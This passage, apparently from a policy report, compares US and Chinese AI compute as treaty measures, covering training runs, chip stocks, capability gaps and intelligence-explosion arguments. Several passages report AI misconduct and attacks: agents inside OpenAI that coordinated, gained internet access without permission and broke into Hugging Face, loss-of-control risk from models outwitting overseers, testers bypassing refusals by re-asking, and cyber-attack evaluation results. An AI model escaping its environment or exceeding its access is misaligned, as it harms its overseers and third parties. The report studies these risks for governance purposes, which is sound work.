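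The total leaves out four groups of chips. AMD sold about 22,000 H100-equivalents to China. ChinaTalk credits nine smaller Chinese makers, led by Alibaba and including Baidu and Cambricon, with about 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimates for smuggled chips are 159,000 for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, when Huawei made only slightly more. The largest group is chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, which ChinaTalk puts at about a million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

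Including all of these, ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article reached almost the same number by estimating how much compute it would take to train and run China's models. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones. Even 2.8 million is small by global standards, since Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

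China's largest runs show little sign of this growth in hardware. Epoch AI's list has four Chinese models above 10²⁵ FLOP:

- GLM-4-Plus, from the developer Zhipu, at 3.6 × 10²⁵
- Doubao-pro, from ByteDance, at 2.5 × 10²⁵
- GLM-4, also from Zhipu, at 1.2 × 10²⁵
- Pangu Ultra, from Huawei, at 1.1 × 10²⁵

Only Pangu Ultra came out in 2025. Epoch AI inferred the figure for GLM-4-Plus from benchmark scores, so Doubao-pro is the largest run it could estimate from the model's size and training data.

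A shortage of chips can't be the whole reason. China's counted stock at the end of 2025 could in theory supply, in nine days, as many H100-hours as Grok 4's training took. But those chips are spread across many companies and sites, and Huawei's chips may perform below their rating. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

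### The gap between the United States and China

Dividing the American figures by the Chinese ones gives three different histories:

| American figure ÷ Chinese figure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run to date | More than 5 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Installed stock | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Year's additions | No figure | 10 | 16 |

Measured by largest training run, the gap between the United States and China narrowed sharply in 2024 and then widened. The compute estimates for both runs behind the low 2024 ratio are imprecise, but the best-documented models of that year, Llama 3.1 405B and Doubao-pro, also give a low ratio, 1.5. If Google DeepMind counted as British, the American figure for 2024 would be 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the United States and China would be almost level.

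The ratio for 2025 is much less certain because the list stops halfway through the year. A Chinese run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 37,000 H100s for 90 days, which several Chinese companies might have managed. One such run would have cut the ratio from 14 to 5. The gap widened in the first half of 2025, but it is unclear how large it was by December.

The gap in installed stock probably widened throughout. Epoch AI's figure of "just over 5%" for China's share would make the final ratio nearly 14 instead of 12. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips lowers the ratio to about 8, still higher than in 2023. The widening disappears only at the top of the smuggling range, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which brings the ratio back to about 5. The two counts by location, from customs data and from the list of large clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), give a smaller ratio of 5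 to 7 but no yearly series.

Measured by annual chip additions, the gap widened from 10 to 16 if smuggled chips are excluded. With median smuggling estimates for both years, it widened from 7 to 9, but those estimates are so uncertain that the gap could have narrowed. The comparison can't start earlier because there is no figure for the American ownership share at the start of 2023.

It is impossible to tell whether the gap widened or narrowed when chips are counted by user. ChinaTalk's figure for remote access covers a single date, and some of the million chips in it may belong to American companies and so already be counted in the American stock.

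If a treaty signed at the end of 2024 had divided a fixed set of duties between the United States and China in proportion to their figures, China's share would have been 42% by largest run, 11% by stock and 9% by additions. A year later, its share would have been between 6% and 8% by all three measures. A single Chinese run as large as Grok 4 would then have raised China's share by largest run to 50%, even if China hadn't bought another chip.

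## How well the largest training run tracks dangerous capability

The largest American training run was 1.4 times the size of China's at the end of 2024 and 14 times a year later. If the size of the largest run tracks danger, China went in twelve months from being nearly as dangerous as the United States to being a minor contributor. Whether that is believable depends on a short argument:

1. More training operations give a more capable model.
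2. New capabilities bring new dangers, which appear first in the most capable model.
3. So the state with the largest training run adds the most to catastrophic risk.

The argument is plausible, but the link between compute and capability has many exceptions. Having a model level with the best of the day also matters much more for some dangers than for others.

### Compute and benchmark scores

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For some models, Epoch AI lists the score next to an estimate of training compute:

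| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
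| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

The compute figure for Grok 3 is lower than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. Even so, models with similar scores used very different amounts of compute. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used less than 1% of Grok 4's compute and scored within 2.4 points of it, which is inside the margin of error. Scores also changed without added compute, as when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained six points in three months with no change in its listed compute.

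In a straight-line fit to thirteen 2025 models that have both a compute figure and a score, the score rises only about two points for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute accounts for about a sixth of the variation in scores.

That probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Errors in the compute estimates flatten the line, and many of the best closed models are missing because nobody has a usable estimate for them. The thirteen models also come from developers with very different methods. Scaling laws apply when a developer keeps its methods the same and uses more compute, but a treaty would compare states whose developers use different methods.

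OpenAI's o1 is the clearest case of a large gain from little extra training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff think the extra reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If so, it would have raised total training compute from GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to at most 4.2 × 10²⁵. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

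It isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and some of the gain comes from the compute that o1 uses to answer questions. A count of training operations excludes that compute. It also excludes tools such as web search, which can improve a finished model's results without further training.

Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to appear where developers spend the most compute. This seems right as a long-run tendency, because a company with a lot of compute can adopt an efficient method too. The tendency is much less reliable for ranking two particular models.

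### Training compute as a first filter

Much of this was already in dispute in 2024, when Heim and Koessler argued for using training compute as an initial filter. A regulator would set a threshold, ignore most models below it and look more closely at those above. Tests of what each model can do would then determine which safety measures its developer had to take.

They compared this with American environmental rules, under which a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller risk assessment. The EU similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Neither number measures harm, but both are easy to check and exclude most cases that don't need a fuller assessment. A developer can also estimate training compute before training begins, whereas it can test capabilities only once a model exists.

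Heim and Koessler knew that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They relied on later tests to catch these gains. In general, they held that duties based on a cruder measure should be less burdensome and more provisional.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ranks compute below capability tests as a guide to danger, and both below an estimate of the risk itself. American aviation rules limit risk directly, to one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to rely on such a limit.

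Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds then in use "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker objected that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, thanks to better data and training methods. Hooker also argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody could justify 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. Known harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data also grow with model size far below either threshold. Hooker recommended a threshold adjusted each year to the models released, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

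Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of the thresholds, which is to filter models for testing. False alarms are tolerable in such a filter, since a large but mediocre model only leads its developer to do some unnecessary testing. Hooker's examples also compare numbers of parameters, but compute depends on the amount of training data too. Several of them compare an old large model with a newer small one, which is better evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date than that compute doesn't help predict capability.

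A filter fails if it misses dangerous models, though, and the 2025 evidence on this favours Hooker. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 Thinking were each trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, so that threshold alone would have missed them. They scored 13 to 20 points above GPT-4, whose training compute exceeds it. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have caught Grok 3 and, if Epoch AI's estimate is right, missed GPT-5. The best defence of the filter is that testers had already seen similar abilities in American models before the Chinese ones appeared.

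A treaty whose duties rose with the size of the largest run would go well beyond what Heim and Koessler recommended. Their filter only has to separate models worth testing from the rest. The treaty would also have to assume that a run ten times larger indicates much greater danger, which the index scores don't support.

### How Chinese developers keep up

China is a good test because its developers have far less compute than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, combined. DeepSeek-R1 used a tenth of the training compute that Epoch AI guesses for o1, the model DeepSeek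 was trying to match.

At the long-run growth rate of roughly fivefold a year, the largest runs take about 17 months to grow tenfold. If only compute mattered, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be about 17 months behind. The actual lag is shorter, partly because a follower trains with newer methods that get more from each operation. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the 2026 model it describes has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2.

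DeepSeek's training cost was low mostly because of its model's design. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, about an eleventh as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so training on each token takes proportionally less compute. DeepSeek also developed a more efficient form of reinforcement learning and a more efficient attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said at the World Economic Forum that Moonshot lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

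Epoch AI doubts that inventiveness explains much of the short lag. Testing new methods takes compute, so richer companies can test more of them, and they can also pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern language model.

Copying published methods helps more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers released their own reasoning models within months of o1. But a follower has to work out which ideas matter and then spend perhaps three months on a training run while the leader keeps advancing. American companies can also copy Chinese methods, especially when the models are open.

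Distillation seems to be the biggest help, because it lets the follower use the results of a training run it didn't pay for. It doesn't take much data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it. Epoch AI tentatively guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation makes training several times more efficient but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

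Distillation has limits too, especially for small student models. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, one with 7 billion scores 49.1% and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do worse on broad knowledge than their scores on popular benchmarks suggest.

A treaty based on the largest training run would misattribute some of this capability, because China's figure leaves out the training of the American teacher model. The American figure stays the same however many foreign companies distil that model.

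The ratio between the two countries' largest training runs was a poor guide to the capability gap. The ratio rose tenfold during 2025, but Epoch AI finds that the capability gap hasn't changed much. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the gap in total compute also stayed about the same, but the installed-stock figures, which leave out smuggled and rented chips, show it widening.

### The gap in late 2026

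Estimates for 2026 differ, largely because they rest on different tests. DeepSeek estimated in its V4 paper that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

CAISI included private tests that developers couldn't have prepared for. One of these, PortBench, has models rewrite software tools in another programming language. V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the public GPQA Diamond questions, the scores were closer, at 90% and 96%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 12 times V4's, and V4 performed about as well as GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model.

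Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) put the gap at about four months, down from more than a year. In October an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached fourth place worldwide on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had only given K3 more post-training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so China's largest run would not have changed under a treaty that counted only pre-training.

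A few days later Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more private questions. By early December K3.1 Pro was in 12th place with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. K3.1 Pro had dropped eight places in about six weeks, mainly because the test had changed. Before the revision, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, had put the performance gap at about 3%.

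The best guess seems to be that Chinese models lag American ones by seven to nine months on tests that developers can't prepare for, and by less on public benchmarks. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The 18-point gap on the new index could mean a longer lag, but converting it to months would require knowing when an American model first scored 47.

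The American companies' crackdown on distillation may show how much it has mattered. For about two months after they strengthened their defences, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models. 佘 sees K3.1 Pro's improvement as proof that Chinese progress doesn't all come from distillation, and Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own architecture. That is fairly weak evidence, since K3.1 Pro builds on a base model from before those two months. The next Chinese base model will be a better test. If the lag grows because distillation has become harder, a state's capability will depend more on its own compute, and the largest run will measure that capability better than it did in 2025.

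### Dangers that start at the frontier

Suppose compute did predict capability perfectly. The largest run would still track only some dangers well.

Loss of control is the danger most closely tied to frontier models. A model would have to outwit the people and systems overseeing it. The most capable models are the most likely to manage this, and they could do so during training or internal testing, before anyone else had a copy. New help with biological weapons would also start with the first model able to provide it. If a single such event could be catastrophic, the state that first develops these capabilities contributes much more to the risk than one seven months behind.

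Nobody has caused a catastrophe of either kind with AI, so there is no record to check this measure against. The nearest evidence is about cyberattacks and comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study warns against applying its results to other abilities. In its tests since 2023, the models best at hacking have always been closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer.

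The jumps also came first in closed models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then went well beyond that trend.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Kimi K3, found a large gap between K3 and the best American models. In one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. According to The Decoder, these results fit an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that K3's developer, Moonshot, had distilled Anthropic's models. A distilled model could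 plausibly match its teacher on popular benchmarks and still be much worse at hacking.

This supports the claim that new dangers appear first at the frontier, but it doesn't show that they appear in the largest runs, because none of these evaluations reports training compute. General capability data from 2025 suggest they often won't appear there. Grok 3 was by far the largest known run when xAI released it, yet Epoch AI scores it slightly below its own smaller version, Grok 3 mini, and below OpenAI's small o3-mini, released the month before. Grok 4 was about level with OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. GPT-5 passed Grok 4 a month later with perhaps an eighth of the compute.

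The measure therefore ranked the right country first in 2025 because of xAI, whose models weren't clearly the most capable. If xAI had been Canadian, the measure would have ranked Canada above the United States, even though American companies would still have had the most capable models.

A developer's choices after the main training run also affect how dangerous a model is. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot deliberately limited the upgraded model's ability to carry out attacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Both models were built from the same base run, so the size of that run can't reflect any difference in danger between them.

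### Dangers that spread

Other dangers grow with the number of people who can use a model without restrictions. A criminal gang can use a model that isn't the best in the world, as long as it is good enough for the gang's purpose and nobody can take it away. Such models are much easier to get when they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. AISI points out that the developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies, and that users can often train the safeguards away.

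AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that lag had been six to ten months. On general capability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far.

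Kimi K3 completed that attack once in ten tries, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed-weight, and the best two succeeded in six and seven tries out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. But publishing the weights would give anyone with enough hardware an ability that a few companies could restrict in the spring.

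The size of the original run doesn't reflect what happens to the model afterwards. Suppose developers in two states each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and one publishes the weights while the other guards them. Both states get the same figure, but the published model adds far more to the danger from criminals. The figures would also stay the same if thieves copied the guarded model. A state whose largest run is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could do more to spread dangerous abilities than one with a run a hundred times larger.

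The lag gives defenders a few months to prepare for what a closed model can already do, if someone tests that model early. The largest run can help inspectors decide where to look, but given Grok 3's results, they should test the models from several of a state's largest runs, and any smaller model that scores unusually well for its compute.

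## What installed chips and annual additions say about risk

After a training run ends, the same chips can run copies of the finished model, carry out experiments for the next one or begin another large run. A state's stock of chips therefore affects catastrophic risk by limiting how many AI agents can work at once, how much AI research the state's developers can do, and how quickly the state could train a dangerous model after leaving a treaty. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors.

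### How many agents a stock can run

In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much human work OpenAI's models could do in a day. It started from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using for inference, which can perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so those chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's traffic gave 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

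Converting tokens into work is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But on software tasks set by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day of human work. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that the models can do.

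The median estimate is that one H100-equivalent supports about 15 workers. At that rate, China's counted stock of chips at the end of 2025 could run about 17 million workers and the American stock about 200 million. Both numbers could be badly wrong, but most of the error would affect them equally, so the twelvefold ratio is more reliable. The main error that could affect them unequally comes from chip memory, which H100-equivalents don't account for.

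These numbers are growing quickly. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made in the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. There seems to be enough work for them, since Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If so, the number of chips limits the number of agents.

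Running more agents allows more attempts at any harmful task a model can do. For example, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It did so by working backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. At $2 an hour, $1,000 rents an H100 for 500 hours, so 10,000 H100s could plausibly support hundreds of such attempts a day.

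But some dangerous incidents need very few chips. In 2026 about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, which were supposed to complete hacking tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite this as an example of agents escaping their intended environment. At 15 workers per chip, 1,200 agents need about 80 H100-equivalents. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval for workers per chip, they need about 1,400. A large stock lets a state run many more such agents.

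### Research uses far more compute than final runs

Developers spend most of their research compute on things other than the runs that produce finished models. They test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies:

| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
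|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Spending on research compute | About $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs. They divided each run's operations by the rated speed of an H800 chip and by the chip's utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. Developers pay for a model's research before releasing the model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later.

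The results are rough. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the most expensive combination costs almost five times as much as the least expensive. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is very uncertain, and falls to 12.2% without them. Z.ai's spending figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, so its true share is lower if it also did research on its own hardware.

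The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers have to debug them. If OpenAI's other research achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of its research operations instead of 9.6%.

The largest run is only one of a developer's final runs, so a treaty that counted only that run would miss most of the compute behind new models. This matters most when comparing a leader with a follower. A follower that knows which ideas work can skip much of the experimentation, so two states could have equally large runs even if the leader does several times as much research. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a higher share of their spending to final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and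 three companies are too few to show whether the expectation holds.

### Agents that do AI research

By 2026 the same chips were also running AI agents that did research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown. The company announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

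The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results of an update OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

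By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. That is enough to rent 50 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. A thousand such researchers would need 50,000 H100s, or 3% of the H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and probably fewer because list prices include a profit. Research agents therefore still used fairly few chips, but that may change soon, because Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that agent use was growing much faster than anyone's stock of chips.

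It is less clear how much this has sped up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The Rundown AI points out that this wasn't a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa concluded that a researcher's output had more than doubled, but others at METR disagree.

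### Whether scarce compute would slow an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI doing AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. Better models would do more and better research, which would produce still better models. Chan and colleagues argue that this could happen through software alone, without more chips. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000 tokens. If models matched the best researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading developers employ.

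The main doubt is whether 20 million researchers could do much without more chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses this as an elasticity of substitution between researchers' labour and research compute. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can make up for scarce compute, because researchers can design better experiments and choose them more carefully, but if it is below 1, more labour mostly can't, because ideas still need testing.

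Suppose labour and compute start out equal and have equal weight, and labour then increases a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. In Whitfill and Wu's model, effective research effort becomes about 30 times larger if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, effort nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the current largest models, they got roughly zero, meaning extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. An intelligence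 explosion therefore looks possible under the first version of the model and very unlikely under the second.

The data aren't enough to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, and one check that used a different price for compute lowered the 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the crucial value. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's shares suggest that research uses far more compute than final runs do. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't change the elasticity, because the calculation uses logarithms, but a ratio that changed over the years would. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

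Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. Very small experiments already predict some results at much larger scales, and research might improve those predictions. But small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Using other estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. That calculation ignores limits on compute and data. It also relies on evidence from years when compute grew fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips.

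This dispute affects how much the size of a state's chip stock matters for a treaty. If experiments are the bottleneck, a state with more chips can do research faster, so the size of its stock is important. If labour can replace experiments, better software lets the same chips run more and better automated researchers. A state with a modest stock could then also have an intelligence explosion, and a chip count would miss most of the change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves the split between researchers and experiments to later work. A stock count at least includes the chips used for both.

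### How fast a state could repeat the largest run

Imagine a treaty that bans new large training runs but lets states keep their chips. If a state left, the time it needed to repeat a run would be:

*time = training operations ÷ (chips × rated speed × utilisation)*

For a run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives:

| Stock (H100-equivalents) | At 35% utilisation | At 15% utilisation |
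|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 334 days | 780 days |
| 200,000 | 84 days | 195 days |
| 1 million | 17 days | 39 days |
| 14 million | 1.2 days | 2.8 days |

Each additional chip saves less time as the stock grows. Going from 50,000 to 200,000 chips shortens the run by eight months, while going from 1 million to 14 million shortens it by about two weeks. If the other states needed 60 days to notice the run and agree on a response, a leaver would need about 280,000 H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation to finish first. The United States and China both had far more than that by the end of 2025, so by this test both could have finished first and they posed the same danger, even though one stock was twelve times the size of the other.

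The level depends on the size of the run, though. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that an American national project, with spending comparable to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, could carry out a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. At 35% utilisation, the American stock of 14 million H100-equivalents would take about 16 months to do this, and China's 1.15 million would take almost 17 years. If the danger comes only from runs that large, the difference between the two stocks matters a great deal.

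Better training methods reduce the number of chips a state would need if it left a treaty. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone halve the compute needed to reach a given capability level roughly every four and a half months. At that rate, a year from now, 200,000 H100-equivalents could match today's 84-day run in about 13 days. A treaty that set a permanent safe level of chips would soon be out of date unless research also slowed.

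The sum assumes that all the chips can work on one model. In practice, a state's chips are spread across many buildings and competing companies, and training across distant sites requires very fast links or methods that exchange less data. This is a smaller obstacle for a state with one very large site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Those runs would take 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so the site could repeat Grok 4's run in about a month.

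It also assumes that the state has engineers who know how to manage large training runs. These runs crash, and inexperienced teams may waste weeks of chip time. A state that didn't know which methods worked would also need compute for experiments. If its final run used a tenth of its research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, and the rest ran at the same utilisation, the whole effort would take ten times as long as the final run alone. With 200,000 H100-equivalents, it would take more than two years instead of 84 days. But a state that was already training leading models when it joined the treaty would have done most of those experiments, and another state might copy the methods that worked.

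Repeating Grok 4's training run would produce a dangerous model only if a run of that size is enough to produce one, and benchmark scores show that size and capability are only loosely related. The government would also have to take the chips away from paying customers, which might be politically difficult. For these reasons, the exit time is a lower bound, most useful for identifying states that couldn't do the run quickly even if everything went well.

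### Most chips don't serve frontier developers

The strongest argument against measuring the stock is that many AI chips have little to do with the most capable models. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five best-equipped frontier developers were using the following at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
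| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million |
| Total | 6.1 million |

Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, their share was 38%. If installation was slower and only 12 million were running, it was 51%, so the conclusion isn't quite certain.

Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and runs Gemini for businesses. In mid-2025 Meta used roughly half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Some of the remainder goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for video, biology and robotics.

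All five of those developers are American. Another country, like the invented state Belmar, could host a large stock of chips for cloud customers without having any company able to train a leading model. It would still have heavy duties under this measure, although a new dangerous ability is unlikely to appear there first.

This objection is strong if the treaty aims to measure what a state is doing now. It is weaker against using the stock of chips to measure what a state could do, because owners can often switch chips to other work. According to OpenAI's September report, preliminary evidence in August 2026 suggested that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI required it to run in more secure environments. The number of chips doing reinforcement learning with models of Astra's class fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the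 freed chips. Moving chips from a recommendation system to a large training run would be harder than moving them between models in one research organisation, but a determined government could probably do it.

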